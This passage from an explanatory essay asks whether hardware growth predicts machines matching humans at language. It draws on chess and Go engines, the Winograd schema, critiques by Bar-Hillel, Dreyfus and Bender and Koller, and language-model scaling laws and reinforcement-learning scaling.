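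Hippke (2021) then ran the opposite experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He gave Rebel 6, a strong 1990s program rated 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium, about 200 times as much computing power. In 1,911 games against the much newer Stockfish 13, it drew 18 and won none. From that score he calculated that the faster hardware had raised Rebel's rating by 274 points. The gap between Rebel on its old machine and Stockfish on a 2020 PC was 1,215 points, so hardware alone closed 23% of it.

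The 242-point slope predicts a gain of about 560 points from 200 times the computing power, twice what Rebel actually gained. One likely reason is that the slope includes the benefit of ideas that arrived alongside the hardware. Thompson and colleagues describe their result as covering computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Diminishing returns are another reason, and they make hardware's share of the gains depend on the period. When Hippke compared two versions of Stockfish about eight years apart, the eightfold growth in computing power over that time closed 189 points of a 379-point gap, or half.

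Even experiments like Hippke's can't settle how much hardware contributed to progress in chess. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had asked to see an old program run on new hardware. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Programmers write for the machines they have, and Rebel's developers had no reason to prepare it for a computer 200 times as fast. The Rebel experiment may therefore understate hardware's contribution.

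The Stockfish experiment has a related weakness. Christiano pointed out that some of the knowledge in modern chess programs comes from running enormous numbers of games on modern computers. A 1994 PC could have run a champion program, but programmers in 1994 might not have been able to write one without faster computers to discover which ideas worked. Testing the finished program on a slow machine can therefore miss some of hardware's contribution to progress, though nobody has measured how much this mattered in chess.

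### Go and two forecasts

It looked as if better hardware wouldn't be enough to win at Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Thompson and colleagues recall that in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer".

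People had two good reasons to be pessimistic about computer Go. A Go player has over 200 moves to choose from on an average turn, so the game tree grows much faster than in chess. Scoring a position is also much harder. A program has to work out which groups of stones are safe from capture, not just count the stones, and settling this for a single group can mean searching from a thousand to a million positions. More than ten groups may be in doubt at once, and the fate of one can affect its neighbours.

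Ten years later the best programs still couldn't beat good amateurs, and the leading Go programmers dismissed brute force. Hsu nevertheless forecast in 2007 that someone could build a champion-level Go machine within ten years, using the same kind of intensive search as Deep Blue. He wanted to shrink the search tree with another kind of pruning, in which the program checks whether a player would still be doing well after skipping a turn. If so, it can stop examining that line. He also planned to save the results of local fights and reuse them elsewhere in the tree, since a fight in one corner often doesn't affect another.

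The rest of Hsu's plan relied on faster hardware. A single modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue. Combining 480 such chips would give another factor of 100, and ten more years of Moore's law would give a third factor of 100. Together, these would make a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue, although Hsu's gut feeling was that a trillion positions a second, or 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough.

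By then, other researchers had started to do without the scoring rule. They used a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who use it themselves, explain in *Go-bot, Go*. Starting from the position to be judged, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many times. If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time and those after move B only 54%, A is probably better. As results accumulate, the program spends more of its time on the promising moves, but it keeps trying the neglected ones in case their early results were misleading. In its simplest form, the method requires no knowledge of Go except the rules.

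Go programs improved quickly after researchers adopted this method around 2005. In 2009 the program Fuego beat a top professional without a handicap on a small 9-by-9 board. The method also let programmers make Go programs stronger by adding computing power. In the middle of the range of computing power, according to Grace, a program won about 65% of its games against a copy of itself with half the computing power, though each further doubling helped less. By 2014 the best program played the full-sized game like a very strong amateur, and Schaeffer and colleagues reported that progress had slowed.

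AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015. Many people had expected such a win to take at least ten more years, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players ever, 4–1. AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search but added neural networks that had learned from expert games and then from playing against itself. One network suggested moves worth considering and another estimated who was winning. They provided the judgement that nobody had been able to write down as a scoring rule.

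Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power playing Lee as Deep Blue used playing Kasparov. They assume that AlphaGo had about 75 times as many processors and that each was about 100 times as good. They had to guess at how to compare very different chips, and they say the true number may be much higher. The estimate leaves out the computing power used to train AlphaGo's networks.

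### What Hsu got right

Hsu was right about the date, since the win came a year before his 2017 deadline, but he was wrong about the method. The winning program relied on learned judgement rather than exhaustive search. His gut estimate of a 5,000-fold increase looks close to AlphaGo's 7,500-fold increase, but this is partly luck, because Hsu was counting positions searched. AlphaGo looked at far fewer positions than Deep Blue and did much more computing on each.

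Hsu's success is still some evidence for the hardware argument. Hut's forecast was eighty years too long, and Hsu did far better by asking how much computing the game needed and when it would be available. A defender of the argument can add that cheap computing power made several methods possible and one of them worked, so it didn't matter which. One commenter on Christiano's post took roughly this view of Go, arguing that neural networks made the difference because new hardware had made them practical, and that their algorithms were comparatively old. On that reading, Go is a good example of the premise that methods will follow once the hardware exists.

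The same commenter gave an example that points the other way. KataGo, a later Go program with trained networks, plays at the level of a strong amateur on one core of an ordinary processor, even with almost no search. He said that older programs couldn't reach that level even on large computing clusters. If he is right, more computing power during the game was not what those programs needed. A forecaster in 2007 who knew the hardware trend perfectly, but didn't know that networks could learn to judge a Go position, could only have guessed that a champion program would arrive by 2016. It is unknown whether Hsu's own design would have produced one by 2017.

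Go therefore gives more support to the claim that machines will eventually match humans than to the claim that we can predict when from hardware trends. It is also only one case, and an unusually favourable one. Random games and self-play both work because a program can apply the rules of Go by itself and determine for certain who has won, so with enough computing power it can generate as many practice games as it needs.

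## Is language the same kind of problem as a game?

The hardware argument assumes that language is the same sort of problem as chess or Go and only needs more computing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this assumption in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), denying that intelligent activities "differ only in their degree of complexity". A few years earlier, a ten-year-old novice had beaten one of the best-known chess programs. Dreyfus classed chess and Go as formal activities, which have explicit rules even though nobody can calculate every possibility. He classed translating a natural language as non-formal, because it depends on a context that nobody has spelled out. His table of suitable programs lists "None" for non-formal activities.

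### What the rules of a game provide

The rules of chess and Go are complete, so a program can play and score a whole game without help. English has rules too, but nobody has a full list of them. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. If a trophy doesn't fit inside a suitcase "because it is too small", "it" means the suitcase. But if the reason is that "the trophy is an awkward shape and it is too small", "it" can hardly mean the suitcase, although no other reading makes sense. The paper describes such constraints as "complex and not fully understood".

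Unlike a game, a conversation also has no result that a program can compute. Two people may disagree about whether an answer was helpful, and checking whether it was true may require evidence from outside the conversation.

Self-play needs both complete rules and a computable result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. It started with a neural network with random settings. For any position, the network gave each move a probability and estimated the final result. Before each move in training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations, using the network's estimates where earlier Go programs had used random games. When the game ended, the program scored it by the rules as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1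 for a loss. It then adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual score and its move probabilities closer to the moves the simulations had favoured. It used the improved network to play the next games.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, or nearly 1,400 a second. It also played 24 million games of shogi and 21 million of Go. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games and only 64, of a newer type, to train the networks on them. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than the program Stockfish, and in a later match of 100 games it won 28 and drew the rest. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

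According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. That is good evidence that chess, shogi and Go are the same kind of problem. It isn't evidence that language is too, because if two copies of a chatbot talked to each other, the rules of English wouldn't determine which had given the better replies. Programs can check their own answers in some tasks set in words, such as arithmetic and programming, but most of what people say can't be checked this way.

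### The box in the pen

Everything AlphaZero needed to learn about Go follows from the rules, even though no expert could write it all down. But reading English requires knowledge that isn't in the rules of English. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel showed this with a very short story in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). A small boy called John hunts for his missing toy box and is delighted when he discovers it. The sentence that gives its location is "The box was in the pen."

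"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator will usually need a different word for each. Any fluent reader chooses the enclosure without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to make the same choice.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start research on machine translation, had suggested that a program could settle the meaning of any word by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for an intelligent reader. A reader chooses the playpen because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. The story doesn't include these sizes, so a program without that knowledge could process the whole book and still not have it. Neighbouring words can even mislead a program. If it always chose the writing pen when "inkstand"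 was nearby, it would translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues first asked why someone couldn't just give the machine the knowledge. He thought this would take a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. If you know that there are eight chairs in a room, you also know that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. You infer these facts when you need them instead of storing them. He allowed that a machine might make such inferences, but said nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make the right ones in the right circumstances.

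He also warned against judging how much work remained by the progress so far. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that cuts these to about eighty has removed almost all of them, but he expected the rest of the task to take many times as much effort, and a few per cent of it never to be possible.

The argument is strong against the programs of 1960, because programmers had to enter every piece of knowledge by hand and nobody could type in everything a translator needs to know. But it doesn't rule out a machine getting that knowledge some other way, so he went further than his proof when he wrote "imaginable". He was right that speed and memory alone would not have helped, since he had already granted the machine enough of both to handle a whole book.

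### Is success at games a first step?

Dreyfus borrowed the point about infinite facts to distinguish games from ordinary life. In chess, everything relevant is on the board or in the rules. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. A machine could never finish checking every such fact, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race. Language is also circular, because a word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings depend in turn on that word. Dreyfus thought people avoid this circularity by leaving meanings partly vague, which he believed a digital computer could not do.

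If he was right, success at a formal task is no sign of progress towards a non-formal one. He found a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" throughout AI research. In translation, researchers quickly built a mechanical dictionary, and then five government agencies spent about $16 million over ten years on what he called the field's "most unequivocal failure". He compared AI researchers to the alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent several hundred years trying to turn lead into gold, though their early success wasn't a step towards making it.

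Dreyfus's record on chess counts against him. He thought that judging a chess position was hard for much the same reason as judging the meaning of a word, because what counts as "danger" depends on the whole situation, and he expected little progress in chess or Go. He did say that the obstacle was practical in chess but one of principle in everyday life. Still, a program later learned to judge a whole Go position without anyone defining "danger", which is a reason to doubt his similar argument about words. He also conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain, but he dismissed the idea because nobody knew the equations and because solving them would take too long. Faster hardware could answer the second objection.

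William Benzon, who writes the blog New Savanna, made a similar distinction after the release of GPT-3. He pointed out that chess, given a rule that stops endless games, is finite like tic-tac-toe, and is hard only because of the size of its game tree. Chess has six kinds of piece and 64 squares. A language has tens or hundreds of thousands of words, with no sharp rules for using them, and its "board" is the whole world. He therefore thought it a category mistake to expect computing power to do for translation what it had done for chess.

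Games were easier than language mainly because a program could find out, millions of times, whether its judgement had been right. Games are also finite, unlike language, but that difference probably isn't what mattered. No program beat a champion by searching the whole chess tree. AlphaZero won by judging positions it had never seen, and a program that handles language also has to deal with new cases.

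### Watson, a quiz player

IBM's Watson is a useful test case because it played a game in English. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants ever on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The clues could be about almost anything and often contained puns, so Watson needed knowledge beyond the rules of the game. But it was still a game, with a short correct answer to each clue and a running score.

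Watson first identified the type of answer a clue required, such as a person or a city. It searched about 200 million pages of stored text for possible answers, then compared them using more than a hundred scoring methods. One method might check whether the dates fitted, and another whether passages mentioning the answer resembled the clue. IBM's engineers had set each method's weight using old clues with known answers. Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the best answer was high enough.

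An early version took about two hours per clue on a single processor, far too slow for television. The machine that played the match had 90 servers with a total of 2,880 processor cores, which cut the time to about three seconds. It could perform roughly 80 trillion operations a second, close to the 100 trillion that Moravec thought would match a human brain.

Yet nobody could have a conversation with Watson. IBM had thousands of old clues with answers to practise on, but no comparable set of correct answers existed for conversation. Watson also handled each clue separately and looked for a name or a short phrase, so it had no way to follow an exchange or build on an earlier remark. It once repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given, because it received the clues as text and couldn't hear the other players. More servers would have helped it find short answers faster, but would not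 have enabled it to hold a conversation. In 2011, then, Watson seems to have lacked a method for conversation, even though its hardware was about the size Moravec had asked for.

### Text as encyclopedia and scorekeeper

Language models offer a way around both difficulties. People have already written down much of the knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought no one could supply, though rarely as explicit facts. Few authors state that a toy box is bigger than a fountain pen, but they do write about toddlers climbing out of playpens and pens leaking in shirt pockets. A program that learns from enough such sentences can infer the sizes.

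Text also provides the score that language seemed to lack. A program that predicts the next word of a sentence can check its guess against the word the author wrote, and it can do this with any text. Bar-Hillel had little hope for methods of this general sort. His survey of the field, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), includes a critique of "the Overestimation of Statistics".

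The score is not as good as the one in chess, because it measures how well a program predicts what people write, including their mistakes, and not whether a statement is true or useful. A program also cannot produce more human writing by running faster, as AlphaZero could produce more games. But a computer can calculate the score billions of times without asking a person, which removes much of the advantage that games had.

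### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that might have shown whether programs could acquire this kind of knowledge. He called it the Winograd schema challenge, after an example by Terry Winograd. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, where the change alters what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. Working this out requires knowing how objects fit into containers, which is very close to the knowledge needed to understand Bar-Hillel's sentence.

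Levesque and his colleagues tried to rule out shortcuts. They used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that ignored the crucial word would score 50%, while people score about 95%. They also rejected sentences that a program could solve by word association, such as one asking whether a racecar or a school bus was going "fast".

At the only formal contest, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on similar pronoun questions. Most of the entrants had hand-coded the knowledge needed for the published examples, and their programs did no better than chance on new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original collection to 2018, at 57.1%. Kocijan and colleagues report that language models reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. Researchers had trained these models first on large amounts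 of ordinary text and then on questions in the style of the test.

Some people had expected this and thought it would prove little. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned in an email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, predicted that a smart graduate student would crack it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first program to do much better than chance. Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the challenge's developers, now agree that solving it is no substitute for common sense.

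Critics of the test cite several weaknesses. Researchers found that simple word associations solved 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set. A program that got all of those right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, so this flaw could explain the 2018 result but not a score of 90%. Another group blamed high results on lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and knowledge that had leaked in from large training sets. When they corrected for these, existing models scored significantly lower. Models that chose the right answer also often failed to pick the right explanation for it.

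Whether the leaked knowledge is a flaw depends on what the test is for. A few hundred pronoun questions are too narrow a sample of common sense in general, and a program that has practised on thousands of similar ones may know little else. But Bar-Hillel claimed that no program could acquire the knowledge at all, and for testing that claim it doesn't matter if the program got it from training data. His claim is hard to maintain as he stated it, even allowing generously for the test's flaws.

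### Can a machine learn meaning from text alone?

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a language model can't learn meaning from text alone, however much text it has. Better scores would not answer this objection. They distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to convey. What speakers want to convey is about something outside language, such as a window they would like someone to open. A language model, as they define it, is trained only to predict strings of text, so it is given the expressions but never what speakers used them to convey.

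Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict one islander's replies to the other. One day it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. Small talk goes well. When the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", which had followed similar messages before. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no idea what sticks or bears are, so it can't help. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

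*To Dissect an Octopus* describes the debate over this claim as a source of "sometimes outright confusion", partly because there are two claims. The first is about what counts as meaning, and no test result could refute it. The second is a prediction that a system of this kind would fail a sufficiently sensitive test because it can't connect its words to the world. Only the second bears on the hardware argument, whose conclusion is that machines will use language as well as people do.

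Bender and Koller's prediction looked better in 2020 than after GPT-4 came out in 2023. The octopus had heard only two people chatting, whereas a language model learns from a vast amount of writing, including instructions for building things and advice about bears. GPT-4 doesn't clearly refute the prediction, because OpenAI also trained it on people's judgements of its answers, and Bender and Koller were writing about systems that learn from text prediction alone. They also accepted that language models might become important components of a machine that does understand.

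If Bender and Koller are right about behaviour, language is a different kind of problem from a game. The octopus in their thought experiment learns English only by intercepting people's messages. It is already excellent at finding patterns, so a faster brain would not help it. It would need to see the things the words refer to, such as coconuts.

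## How does more computing power make a machine better at language?

A language model learns by guessing the next token in text that people have written. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program measures the model's error, called the loss, by taking minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token and averaging this over a large amount of text. If the model gave the right token a probability of 5%, the loss on that token is 3.0. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero.

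The program uses these errors to improve the model. It works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the loss, moves each one a little in that direction, and repeats this with the next batch of text. This process favours parameter values that capture facts such as the sizes of pens and playpens, because those facts make the text slightly easier to predict.

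More computing power makes it possible to train a model with more parameters, which let it capture finer patterns, and on more text, which contains rarer words and facts. During training, predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

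### The first scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as model size, data and training compute grow. The models had from as few as 768 parameters to as many as 1.5 billion, and were trained on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages. The loss fell so smoothly that fitted formulas, called scaling laws, could describe it. Each tenfold increase in training compute, if divided well between parameters and text, cut the loss by about 11%. The trends held over a more than millionfold range with no sign of bending.

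A model's layout mattered much less. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrow layers. These comparisons were all between transformers, the design behind today's language models, so they don't show how much the transformer itself contributed. Still, this was better evidence for the hardware argument than chess could provide. Hanson had suspected that progress in some fields had little to do with processor speed, but the formula connected computing power directly to a measure of language.

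Kaplan and colleagues also used the formula to recommend, mistakenly, that a developer with ten times the budget should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 accordingly had 175 billion parameters but learned from only 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they compared two models trained with about the same amount of compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, where it beat Gopher by more than seven points.

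Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had erred by using the same schedule for long and short training runs, when the adjustments to the parameters should shrink at a rate that suits the length of the run. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues analysed over 900 runs and found that this made little difference. They traced the disagreement to three other choices by Kaplan's team, which had left out the computation in the model's last layer, used too long a warm-up at the start of training, and kept the same training settings for models of every size. These choices distorted the results most for small models, which changed the slope of the trend line that researchers then extended to large ones.

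### Working through the formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one equation:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the part that no model can remove, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for having a limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, they give:

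- training compute: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP
- parameter term: 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 = 0.083
- text term: 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 0.163
- loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = about 1.94

Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text takes a hundred times the computing power. The parameter term falls to 0.038 and the text term to 0.086, which lowers the loss by only 6%, to about 1.81. But the part above the floor, which is the only part a model can improve, halves from about 0.25 to 0.12. Halving it again would take roughly another hundredfold increase in computing power so, as in chess, steady gains require exponential growth.

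This also explains why researchers quote two different exponents for how fast loss falls with computing power. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) points out that Kaplan's value of 0.05 describes the whole loss, while the value of about 0.15 from Hoffmann's work describes only the part above the floor.

The constants have not held up well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed most of the data from a published chart and found that the 2022 formula fitted it badly. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, and the 2022 paper had rounded one exponent too much. The new fit gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, falling to 1.89 with a hundred times the computing power. The main practical conclusion survived, because the new fit supports the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann's team had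 used for Chinchilla. The original constants implied about 70.

But the new fit moved E from 1.69 to 1.82, a change as large as the gain that the old formula predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. We therefore can't use the formula to say with much confidence how close models are to the limit. The equation may also have the wrong form. *Skaling* (2026) uses a different form, which roughly halves the error in predicting losses within the range of one large set of training runs.

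Kaplan and colleagues found that two of their formulas contradicted each other beyond about 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. They speculated that transformers might by then have learned all the reliable information in text. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used more than twenty times 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-4 was far more capable than the models before it. It looks as if the formulas stopped holding before the models reached a limit.

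Developers no longer follow the 20-to-1 ratio. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta reportedly trained its Llama 3 70B model on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount. Training on this much text uses up the limited supply much faster.

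### Why a small fall in loss can mean a large gain in skill

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. At a loss of 1.81, the probability is about 16%. This small improvement applies to every token, and the probabilities multiply, so over a passage of 100 tokens the better model gives the actual text a probability hundreds of thousands of times higher.

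The improvement is also spread unevenly. Most tokens are either easy to predict, like the "of" in "because of", or close to impossible, like the name of a new character. Only a few depend on understanding. Suppose a 1,000-token explanation of a maths problem contains five tokens that state results the reader has to work out. If a model's probability for each of those five rises from 10% to 90%, it goes from usually failing the problem to usually solving it. Yet its average loss on the passage falls by only 0.011, less than a tenth of the fall in the worked example.

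For the same reason, we can't use the formula to predict which skills will appear. The loss is an average, and many different combinations of better and worse predictions produce the same average. Kaplan and colleagues compared the fall in loss to economic growth, which can be smooth even though nobody can use it to predict which technologies are coming.

Scores on tests of a particular skill can also rise suddenly. If an answer takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right only 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. A researcher who tested only small models would see almost only failures and have little to extrapolate from. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes some abilities as hard to predict because small models all seem to perform alike.

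In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data to check how often researchers could predict test scores from the loss. They found that scores closely followed a simple linear scaling law only 39% of the time, and that small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds that performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow, and on others gets worse and then better.

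The same paper also reports that models trained on the same text have about the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. A lower loss therefore does mean a more capable model, but researchers have to train and test models to find out what they can do at each level of loss. This makes it hard to predict when machines will match people in language. We can use a hardware trend to estimate how many FLOP will be affordable in a given year, and a scaling law to convert that into a loss, but nobody knows the loss at which a model would use language as well as a person does.

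### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which usually comes after next-token training. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Like self-play in Go, this uses computing power to produce practice material. But it works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

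More computing power also allows longer reasoning. A reasoning model writes out its working before it replies, often at great length, so it can break a problem into parts, try one approach, find a mistake and try another. Inference compute is the number of operations a trained model uses to produce an answer, and an answer with thirty times as much working takes roughly thirty times as much of it.

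Reinforcement learning has its own scaling laws, which are less well tested. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling. The formula is

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where R0 is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, M is the amount needed to get halfway to the ceiling, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, spending ten times M achieves 91% of the possible gain, and spending a hundred times M achieves 99%. After that, more computing power is almost useless unless somebody finds a way to raise the ceiling.

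*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most developers stop long before they reach the ceiling. A simpler formula, in which each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points, fits the results about as well. When the researchers doubled the computing power, both formulas predicted mathematics scores reliably but were less accurate for coding and planning. Kaplan's curves covered a far wider range of computing power than a single doubling.

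### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Loss doesn't measure how much these methods have helped, because reinforcement learning doesn't train models to predict text. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score, so models given different tests can be compared. Its scale sets Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

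These two rates come mostly from different periods, so other changes may account for some of the difference. Comparing similar models is more informative. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model on the same day. Epoch AI reports a score of 144.8 for the version that reasons at length and 139.0 for the version that answers directly. At the older rate of progress, that gap would have taken about a year to close. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, the highest of any model without reasoning on Epoch's trend line, but five points below the reasoning model o1, which had come out two months earlier.

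Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capabilities and found strong evidence of it in three. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast as before. But developers had started using more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and longer reasoning within the same few months, so Epoch couldn't separate their effects. The three measures that showed acceleration also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Progress may not have accelerated in tasks like writing a tactful letter, which matter more to whether machines can match humans in language.

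The unit of measurement is also open to criticism. Elo points have a definite meaning in terms of games won, but *General capability*, a forum post, argues that points on the Epoch index are more like IQ points, because the size of each interval depends on the assumptions of whoever built the scale. The index can still show that reasoning models are better than comparable models without reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that progress in capability itself has become 14/6 times as fast.

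### The case against relying on scale

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord accepts that models have improved but argues that the recent gains are too expensive to continue for long. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he says that the growth of next-token training stalled and developers turned to reinforcement learning and inference compute instead. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates from OpenAI's published results that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could make such increases at first because they had been doing so little reinforcement learning, but Ord expects increases of this size to become impractical soon.

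Longer reasoning would then be the main source of progress, and developers have to pay for it again with every answer. In one of Ord's examples, reinforcement learning helped a little by itself, but most of the gain came from letting the model write about thirty times as much. Ord (2025) noted in April that the estimated cost of running OpenAI's o3 on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI had risen from $20 to $200 per puzzle, even in its cheaper setting.

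Epoch replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, and that there is too little data on reinforcement learning to be sure of Ord's ratio. Both sides could be right, because the best available model can become more expensive to run while last year's level of ability becomes cheaper. Matching humans in language is a fixed target, so falling costs help bring it within reach. Ord's argument is more of a problem for anyone who expects the recent pace to continue, although the index was still rising at about the same rate in mid-2026.

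Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that if a language model has a small chance of going wrong at each token and can't recover, its chance of producing a sound answer shrinks exponentially with length. With a 1% risk per token, a 100-token answer would be sound 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer almost never. The success of reasoning models is strong evidence against this version of the argument, since they do better when they write more. They can go back and correct a mistake, so one bad token need not ruin the answer. LeCun's other main objection, that text contains too little information about the physical world, is harder to dismiss and resembles Bender and Koller's point about the octopus.

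The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued that scaling laws are only observed regularities, like Moore's law, and could stop holding at any time. He is right that they are only regularities. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason for the smooth fall in loss as an open question, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating such a law as a local description of the data rather than a universal theorem. But people can make good predictions from a regularity they can't explain, as chip makers did for decades with Moore's law. Marcus has also argued that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. The finding that models with equal loss have similar abilities partly answers this objection, though only for the abilities that researchers have tested.

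Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry particular weight because he co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist when it bet most heavily on scale. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, 2025). He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, followed by a new age of research (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He thinks researchers now need to find out how to make models learn as efficiently as people do.

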